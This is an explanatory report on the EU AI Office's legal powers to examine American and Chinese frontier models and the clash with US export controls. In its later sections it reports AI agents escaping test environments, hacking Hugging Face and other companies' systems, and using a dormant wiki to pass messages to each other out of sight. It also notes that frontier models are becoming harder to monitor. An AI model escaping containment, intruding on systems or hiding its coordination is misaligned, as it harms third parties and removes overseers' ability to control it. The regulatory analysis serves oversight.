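# Foreign regulators' access to frontier AI models and national security conflicts

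## Who builds frontier models, who wants to examine them, and what access means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. A few companies build these models, nearly all of them based in the United States or China, and their customers are all over the world. Regulators elsewhere, above all the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act), have legal powers to examine the models. But American and Chinese laws on exports and secrecy can forbid the companies to show the models to these regulators.

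In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Cost explains most of the split. The two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to build and run frontier systems, and the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. Few other governments can expect to have a frontier developer at home, so most regulators who want to examine a frontier model have to ask a foreign company for evidence.

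That dependence became obvious in early November 2026, when the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) that had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and was asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, so even an honest answer can be incomplete.

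### Who is asking

Different bodies want access for different reasons, and news reports often conflate them. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, September 2026) reported that an EU body had gained access to Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. That body was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has no enforcement role over general-purpose AI models. A cybersecurity agency wants a model like this to find software flaws before attackers do. ENISA's access does not let the AI Office determine whether Anthropic has met its duties under the AI Act.

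The AI Office is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations under Article 92 of the Act and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It can also fine a provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market.

Government testing institutes, such as the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models largely by agreement with developers. An institute that cannot compel access largely has to accept what developers offer. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least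 20 business days for most outside evaluations. Private evaluators, such as Apollo Research, also negotiate their terms with the companies.

The body with the strongest legal powers doesn't necessarily get the most access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes developers as reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. If the AI Office found a flaw that a testing institute would report back to the developer, that flaw could become evidence in a penalty case.

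### What "access" can mean

Much of the argument is about model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, which developers call parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its developer. Some companies publish their weights, and regulators can download these "open-weight" models like anyone else. Other companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell use of the model over a network, through an application programming interface (API). The disputes over access are mostly about these closed models.

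Charnock and colleagues, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, have catalogued the many things that a company could show an outsider. Reduced to six levels, from the shallowest to the deepest, they come to this:

| Level of access | What a regulator can learn | What a leak could give away | What crosses the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The company's claims about the model, its tests and its safeguards | Nothing new | Only public text |
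| Confidential documents | Full internal test reports, the make-up of the training data, records of incidents and decisions | Training methods that rivals could copy; weak points in the safeguards; hazardous details from biological or cyber tests | Files, or only notes and memory if officials read them on the company's premises |
| API access, safeguards on | How the product behaves for an ordinary customer | Little that a customer could not find out | Questions one way, answers the other |
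| API access, safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing holds it back | Ways round the safeguards; harmful answers; a login that an intruder could use for an attack | The same traffic, with more dangerous answers in it |
| Source code and internal logs | How the filters and agent software work; what a model did in a particular incident | Engineering secrets, customers' data, flaws in the filters | Copies of code and logs, or what an inspector saw on a screen |
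| Possession of the weights | Internal workings, and abilities that questioning does not bring out | The model itself | A complete working copy |

Published documents are the weakest evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that these documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Confidential documents fill part of that gap. Martino Lena argues that an important part remains because providers do not have to identify certain choices as choices, such as what they counted as a conclusive evaluation or why they stopped testing when they did.

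Testing with safeguards off matters because, when a model declines to help with a cyberattack, the tester cannot tell whether it was unable to help or had only been trained to refuse. Developers can settle this by switching off the filters or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models in July 2026, they ran the American models with system-level safeguards disabled. On 41 tasks that required a working attack on a piece of browser software, the strongest closed models achieved the most severe result on 20 on average, and Kimi K3 on none. Woodward and Rogoyski rightly add that this was not a test of the American models as customers get them. Such results are what a regulator needs to know the worst case, but assessing what is on sale in Europe requires tests with the safeguards on.

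Even with safeguards off, a tester sees only the answers to questions somebody thought to ask. Charnock and colleagues note that such testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Studying the model's internal activity can catch things that questioning misses.

The levels are not strictly ordered, though. Virkkunen asked how many incidents took place in Europe, which the weights could not show. Answering that requires logs of the prompts, actions and tool calls of the agents concerned. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, lists an external regulator as the typical investigator who has access only to inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, and who depends on the holder of the model for anything deeper.

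A request for "white-box access" need not be a request for a model's weights. A company can let evaluators study the model's internal activity in depth through a special API, or on its own premises, while the weights stay on its servers. This still carries some risk, because a skilled evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and researchers have shown ways to recover some of the parameters with deeper access. But it exposes far less than sending a copy of the model to regulators in Brussels would.

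Specialists sort access into black-box (questions and answers only), grey-box (some view of the internals) and white-box (full view), but they draw the lines in different places. Charnock and colleagues count a view of the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. *AI Forensics* uses the grey level to mean logs and system settings. A regulator and a company could therefore agree on "grey-box access" and mean different things by it.

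### Export, re-export and deemed export

US export law covers more of these arrangements than the everyday meaning of "export" suggests. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses.

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, so emailing a set of drawings counts as much as mailing a machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Deemed Exports Module*, an older introductory training text, gives the example of a company that sends an item from the United States to Spain. If the Spanish recipient then sends the item to Italy, that is a re-export, and the American rules still apply.

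Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. For example, if a Spanish engineer reads controlled blueprints in a California office, the technology has legally been exported to Spain. Holders of a US green card are exempt. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can happen through conversation or by letting a foreign person look at an item in a way that reveals technology or source code. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, a guide for the laboratory's staff, lists site visits and oral briefings among the ways it can happen, and an inspection by a foreign regulator would normally involve both.

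The US Export Administration Regulations do not cover published information. Not every item subject to the regulations needs a licence, either. Whether it does depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

API access is hard to classify as an export because the user receives answers and not the model. BIS training material distinguished operating a technology from having it released to you, and only release counted as a deemed export. BIS had also advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the supplier ships or transmits nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes a November 2026 rule on advanced chips as a significant exception to it. Neither the training material nor the advice covered querying an AI model, but by analogy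 a company had decent grounds for thinking that a foreign official with a login was not receiving an export.

### Two states, one company

An authority in Brussels can give orders to a company in California through extraterritorial jurisdiction, in which a state attaches duties to a foreign company because it sells in that state's market. Foreign makers of radio equipment, for example, already have to meet EU safety rules before they can sell in the EU, wherever their factories are. The AI Act applies the same principle to providers of AI models.

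The Act's exact scope is disputed. Some lawyers hold that it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model that escapes during testing. In October 2026, a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules to the test phase, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico notes that this broader reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

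United States rules also apply abroad, but through export controls, which cover American items wherever they go. The Bureau of Industry and Security's chip rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires data centres in other countries to check who owns and controls their customers. An American developer with European customers can therefore owe duties to the EU because it sells there, and to the United States because of its location and what it holds.

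Suppose an official at the AI Office, a German citizen working in Brussels, opens an evaluation of a San Francisco company's model. She asks for API access with the safeguards off and asks to see the logs of a test that went wrong and the source code of the filters. The company is willing, but before it can create her login, the Commerce Department writes to say that access by any foreign national needs a licence.

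Flying to California would not help her, because the letter's restrictions depend on her nationality, not her location. Even without the letter, reading controlled source code there would be a deemed export to Germany. The AI Office could hire an American to inspect the code for her, but describing the code to her could itself be a release. Telling her only whether the filters work probably would not be. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, but the members of such a team would face the same restrictions under the letter.

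The company risks a fine in Europe if it refuses her, and it breaks American law if it lets her in without a licence. If it applies for the licence, the Commerce Department decides what the AI Office may see and when.

The US government has already restricted foreign access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", as quoted by RUSI. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, so they never overlapped with the order.

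## What the EU AI Office can demand from a provider outside the EU

Article 2 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application, so the provider's duties begin then. A developer that keeps a model away from European customers mostly avoids those duties, and the AI Office has no power to make it offer the model there.

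Only the AI Office enforces these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities that need a provider's documents can ask the AI Office to request them.

EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which draws on the amended text, shows that the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the power to fine. Models that reached the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period hardly matters for frontier models because developers replace them so often.

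### What a foreign provider owes

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to *Article 53* in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, the provider must document how it trained and tested the model, keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider must cooperate with the Commission "as necessary", so stalling can be a breach.

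Frontier models usually also fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning those whose reach or harmful effects could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes this threshold as under review. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

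The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it could pose in the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Publishing a model's weights exempts its provider from some of the paperwork only if the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before the model goes on sale. Under Article 54, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, the AI Office may write to the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its duties, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. But the representative can only hand over what the provider sends. If the logs and weights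 are in California and American law forbids the provider to send them, the representative can't supply them.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The voluntary Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it by May 2026, but Meta had not.

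A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies, while one that doesn't sign has to show "alternative adequate means" and persuade the Commission that they are good enough. Signing doesn't automatically prove compliance, because the Act reserves a formal presumption of conformity for European harmonised standards.

Signing the Code also has less concrete benefits. Christoph notes that the Commission's guidelines say it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies should expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. For the first year, it treated signatories that fell short of their commitments as acting in good faith, but that leniency ended when enforcement began.

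Signing the Code of Practice does not exempt a provider from the AI Office's powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and both received questions from the AI Office in 2026.

### Requests for information

The AI Office will normally start with documents. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may demand the files that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The second category is much broader and can include records that the company did not write for regulators, such as incident logs, internal test reports and records of why it released a model when it did.

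A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for it. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on general-purpose models, can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

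The Commission has to specify what it wants, so it needs some idea of what exists, and complaints are one way to find out. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on someone else's model report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. These companies work with the model every day and may notice a change in its behaviour well before the Commission does.

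The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. The provider has no right to such a dialogue. If a foreign export law prevents the provider from complying, both sides have reason to want one, because the provider can explain what it may not send and propose an alternative. The provider gains little by prolonging the talks, since the invitation alone restarts the five-year period within which the Commission must impose any fine.

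### Evaluating the model itself

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether the provider is meeting its duties, but only if the Office has first requested documents under Article 91 and the information gathered is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, even if it has not requested any documents.

The scientific panel can prompt a risk investigation with a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. The article allows an investigation "in particular" after an alert, so the AI Office can also act without one. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. A government that fears a quarrel with Washington can object, but the article gives it no veto.

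The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. The details come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation came into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission must now demand access through a formal decision that names the technical means, the components of the model and the conditions. It may also set minimum connection speeds, so that a company can't claim to comply while providing a connection too slow to run the tests.

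The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It may choose them from the scientific panel, through an open call or by public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with any provider, or has had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot block the appointment.

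### How deep the access can go

Article 92 allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, versions without safeguards or models still in development.

The phrase "further appropriate technical means" arguably covers weights. It is open-ended, and it includes source code only as an example. This reading also fits the article's purpose, because questioning a model alone can miss backdoors. But the legislators named source code and did not mention weights, the asset that companies guard most closely, which would be a strange oversight if they had meant to include weights. Access to a model "through" technical means also sounds more like using the model than holding it.

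The European Commission's implementing regulation defines access broadly. Access can include model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and can go further. When the Commission consulted on a draft in the spring of 2026, the law firm CMS (2026) advised its clients to prepare early because the powers were so broad. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the draft for the legal certainty it offered.

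An implementing regulation may fill in the details of a power that Parliament and the member states granted, but it may not enlarge that power, so a provider could ask the EU courts to rule that the list goes too far. The Commission would probably win if it had asked to study the weights on the company's own servers, because the Act's wording is loose enough to allow that and the regulation requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

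A demand for a copy of the model's weights in Brussels would be much harder to defend, because the Commission would have to explain why working on the company's machines was not enough. The regulation provides for a company to send source code to the Commission digitally when it answers a charge, but that provision does not mention weights.

The best argument that the AI Office can demand access to models with safeguards removed rests on two phrases in the implementing regulation. Providers must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and a filter that blocks every question about cyberattacks impedes an evaluation of cyberattack risk. If the company's own testers use a version that never refuses, the reference to employees' access covers that version too.

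A company could argue that Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", meaning the one on sale, and that a version trained without refusals is a different model. This argument is weak for filters, which are separate software that the company can switch off. It is stronger if the company has no version trained without refusals, because the rules require a provider to give access to what it has but do not seem to require it to train a new model for the regulator.

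The AI Office's authority is weakest over unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, cites Articles 3(63) and 2(8), which exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, Article 92 does not apply to a model until the company releases it.

The counter-argument starts from recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. It deals with a company that builds a model into its own AI system and puts the system into service. As the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains, the model then counts as placed on the market unless three conditions all hold:

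- the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others;
- the use does not affect people's rights;
- the model does not pose systemic risk.

A frontier model normally does not meet the last condition. A company that uses its unreleased model as an internal programming agent may therefore already have placed that model on the market. But a recital only guides interpretation, and running a system on servers in California probably does not count as putting it into service in the EU.

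Other parts of the Act do apply before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends, and it must assess risks that stem from a model's development. But the duty to notify does not oblige the provider to let inspectors in. The Commission's position is that a model comes under the Act if it escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this, it would narrow the gap between the duty to notify and a duty to admit inspectors.

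In the meantime, the AI Office can more easily use Article 91. Once a model is on sale, its documentation must cover how it was trained and tested, so the Office can ask what went wrong at those stages. It has no comparable right to the records of a model that the company abandoned before release.

The Commission may also require a provider to disable any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A company that can read the evaluators' questions learns what the regulator suspects. This provision is likely to cause friction with American companies, because the same logs help them detect intruders and would be their obvious evidence if the US Commerce Department asked what a foreign official had seen.

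### Corrective measures

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine.

Access is unusually important because the Commission may ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. A company that blocks the evaluation therefore also blocks the finding those measures require.

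The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would certainly object that removing a model from the market before anybody has examined it is disproportionate, and the Commission would answer that the provider had prevented the examination. This clause is probably the AI Office's strongest power against an outright refusal, but also the one it would least like to use, since European customers would lose access to the model.

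Withdrawal works best on closed models. A company that sells API access can cut off European customers within hours. If it has published the weights, it can stop distributing them, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce a risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph likens this to EU competition cases, in which companies offer to change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding of guilt. A company under American export controls might, for example, commit to running an agreed set of tests itself in front of an observer the US government accepts.

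### Fines

The ceiling for a fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the calculation is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The 15-million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros, where 3 per cent would come to less.

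The Commission can fine a company solely for refusing access. It must show that the company intentionally or negligently failed to make the model available for an evaluation, but not that the model is dangerous or that the company broke any other duty. The other grounds for a fine are breaching the Act's substantive rules, mishandling a request for information and ignoring a measure under Article 93. The article on fines has no exception for a company whose own government forbids it to give access, although the Commission must weigh the gravity of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate.

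Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1 per cent or 7.5 million euros, for refused access and unanswered requests, but Article 101 contains no such ceiling. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the 1 per cent tier in Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information under other parts of the Act, and gives a single ceiling of 3 per cent for providers of general-purpose models. For the company in the example, Christoph's figure would understate the maximum fine by 400 million euros.

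It is less clear whether the cost of refusing would keep growing. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the usual name for a fine that accumulates by the day, when it lists what the Commission should weigh, but it sets no rate for one and does not separately authorise it. If the Commission can impose only a lump sum, a rich company can calculate in advance the most that a refusal will cost. But the Commission could presumably ask again and fine the company for a second refusal.

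### The provider's defence

Providers have the right to learn of proceedings against them, present their views and challenge decisions, according to RGPD's summary of the general rules, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*. The Commission must send its preliminary findings to a provider before fining it.

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to submit a written response of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It can also see the Commission's file at that point, but only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it has named in advance may read the unredacted documents, and they may not share the contents with the company. This protects rivals and complainants whose secrets are in the file.

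A provider can also ask for more time on any deadline, including the one for granting access. It has to give reasons before the deadline expires, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm the investigation. A pending application for an American export licence would probably justify a short extension but not an open-ended one.

In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures before any of this, on a prima facie finding of an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Their legal basis is not especially firm, because the Commission based its regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which authorise rules on conducting evaluations and on proceedings for fines but do not mention interim measures. A company blocked from launching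 a model in Europe this way could reasonably argue that the Commission had given itself a new power.

Appeals go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and in practice start in its lower court, the General Court. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel or reduce a fine but also raise it. A provider should also be able to challenge a demand for access without waiting for a fine, because the Commission makes the demand by formal decision. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision. The provider would have to request a suspension separately, and the deadline would keep running in the meantime.

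### Whether the AI Office can use these powers

Christoph considers the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He gives no budget figures, so the budget claim is hard to test.

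When a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Virkkunen answered for the Commission that the AI Office has more than 140 staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she said that more than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that staffing grew further as enforcement began.

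Pour Demain's target is about four times the size of that safety unit. The real gap is probably smaller, since other units, including those for copyright and transparency, also handle general-purpose models. The AI Office looks worse next to UK AISI, which had around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. UK AISI has no statute to enforce, while the AI Office has to do its testing and also write decisions that will survive in court. The AI Office also recruits from a smaller pool, because its specialists must hold European citizenship and be willing to live in Brussels, which rules out a good share of the people who have worked inside frontier companies.

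The amendments of July 2026 added to the AI Office's workload by giving it more powers in the new Articles 75a to 75d. According to Christoph, the Commission originally proposed making the office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms.

Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but Christoph thinks the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. The independence rules shrink it further, because many of the best evaluators learned their trade by working with the companies, and the Commission must count recent contracts with those companies against an evaluator.

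The criticism is valid for the deepest forms of access. Forty people can read the files of a handful of developers, ask follow-up questions and run some tests through an API. They could not study the internals of several frontier models at once when each has a successor within months, and holding a copy of the weights would require data-centre hardware and heavy security as well as staff. The criticism has much less force when a company refuses access, because proving that a provider missed a deadline is work for lawyers, and the Commission has many of them.

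## The AI Office's first requests to American and Chinese companies

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when it sent providers a questionnaire titled "Simple request for information". The date and title come from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August.

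The requests followed two incidents that became public in July. Agents running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and datasets. ECO reports that there were more than 700 agents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission before the news came out. An official said then that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

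### Who received the August requests

The usual figure of more than 30 companies comes from Commission spokesmen. Borak reported that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission repeated the figure on 1 September but did not name the companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Commissioner Virkkunen later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 of the companies, those with the most advanced models, received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, but did not name the Chinese ones.

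According to Mondaq, the copyright group alone included more than 30 companies, none of which had published a summary of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen's numbers fit the spokesmen's total better. If she is right, only about ten companies received the questions relevant to frontier model access.

### Whether the companies had to answer

The word "simple" in the title is confusing, because under some EU laws a company may decline to answer a simple request, and the Commission then has to send a binding one. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) describes such a case under the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission first asked Microsoft about the generative AI features of its search engine Bing on 14 March 2024. On 17 May it sent a legally binding request that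 gave the company ten days to answer.

According to Mondaq, the AI Act now makes the same distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A company does not have to answer a simple request about such a system, but the Commission can fine it for a false answer. Requests about general-purpose models fall under Article 91, and Mondaq says a company that ignores one risks the maximum fine. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that requests for information "will become mandatory" from August, Agence Europe reported.

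A company that ignored the August questionnaire probably risked a fine. It could have argued that the AI Office had given the questionnaire a label that elsewhere in the Act means a reply is voluntary. To be safe, the Commission would probably have repeated the request as a formal decision before fining anyone.

### What the AI Office asked

In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the safety questions covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). She had given the scientific panel more detail on 9 October, when it held what the European Commission describes as a special meeting on models that escape human control.

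Among other security questions, the AI Office asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Mondaq describes the subject of the security questions as protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks", which covers more than the theft of weights.

The AI Office asked how companies had used outside experts to test their models. Virkkunen called such testing an obligation under the AI Act, but this is debatable. Article 55 requires providers to test their models, while the detailed expectations about outside testers are in the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that testing by its own staff is enough. The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on running outside evaluations, and Virkkunen stressed that evaluators need enough time. A company that gives its testers only a few days will now find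 it harder to claim it didn't know what the regulator expected.

The third subject was how companies monitor a model once it is on the market. It is the least related to the July incidents, which happened during tests.

According to Virkkunen, the companies answered, and in November the AI Office was still analysing the replies. She gave no breakdown by country, so it is unclear how fully the Chinese companies responded, or whether Chinese law limited what they could send. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to describe what providers had handed over, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

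### The questions of 6 November

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article, adds that the AI Office sent its requests because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Constantin repeated the claim but said her outlet had not verified it.

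Virkkunen gave a different account in Lisbon in November, telling journalists that the first requests had gone to the largest companies and concerned their general practices. She said the AI Office had then sent "specific questions" about the incidents only to OpenAI and Anthropic, on Friday 6 November. The July incidents very likely prompted the August question about secure test environments, and Euronews may have been referring to that question. Euronews may also have learned of a separate request that Virkkunen did not mention.

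The word "investigating" was probably premature too. The Commission treats requests for information as a step before a possible formal investigation, and in Lisbon Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a later possibility.

The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected Europe, and which models had behaved unexpectedly. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Another question was about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

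Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the two companies had reported their incidents to the AI Office. But the Commission had acknowledged in September that OpenAI failed to report a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

OpenAI did file a report on another incident from the spring. Its agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to each other. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers had found the agents on the wiki. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the AI Office can't ask about it unless someone else reports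 it. The whistleblower tool the AI Office has launched may help.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The Hugging Face intrusion is a hard case for the Commission because OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released.

The AI Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Article 2(1)) and excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" (Article 2(8)). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, conclude that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts have not agreed on how far the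 AI Office can use its powers over a model before release.

The Commission has given two different answers. It told Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Regnier went further and said that the Commission can enforce the Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if the provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market.

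The Act's text supports the lifecycle claim well. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model with systemic risk. But that duty falls on the provider of a model that the Act already covers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, warns against confusing the question of whether the Act covers a model used only internally with the question of what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover. If OpenAI had later sold the research model in Europe, the AI Office could have asked how OpenAI had contained it during testing. OpenAI says it never released the model, so the lifecycle argument does not settle the matter.

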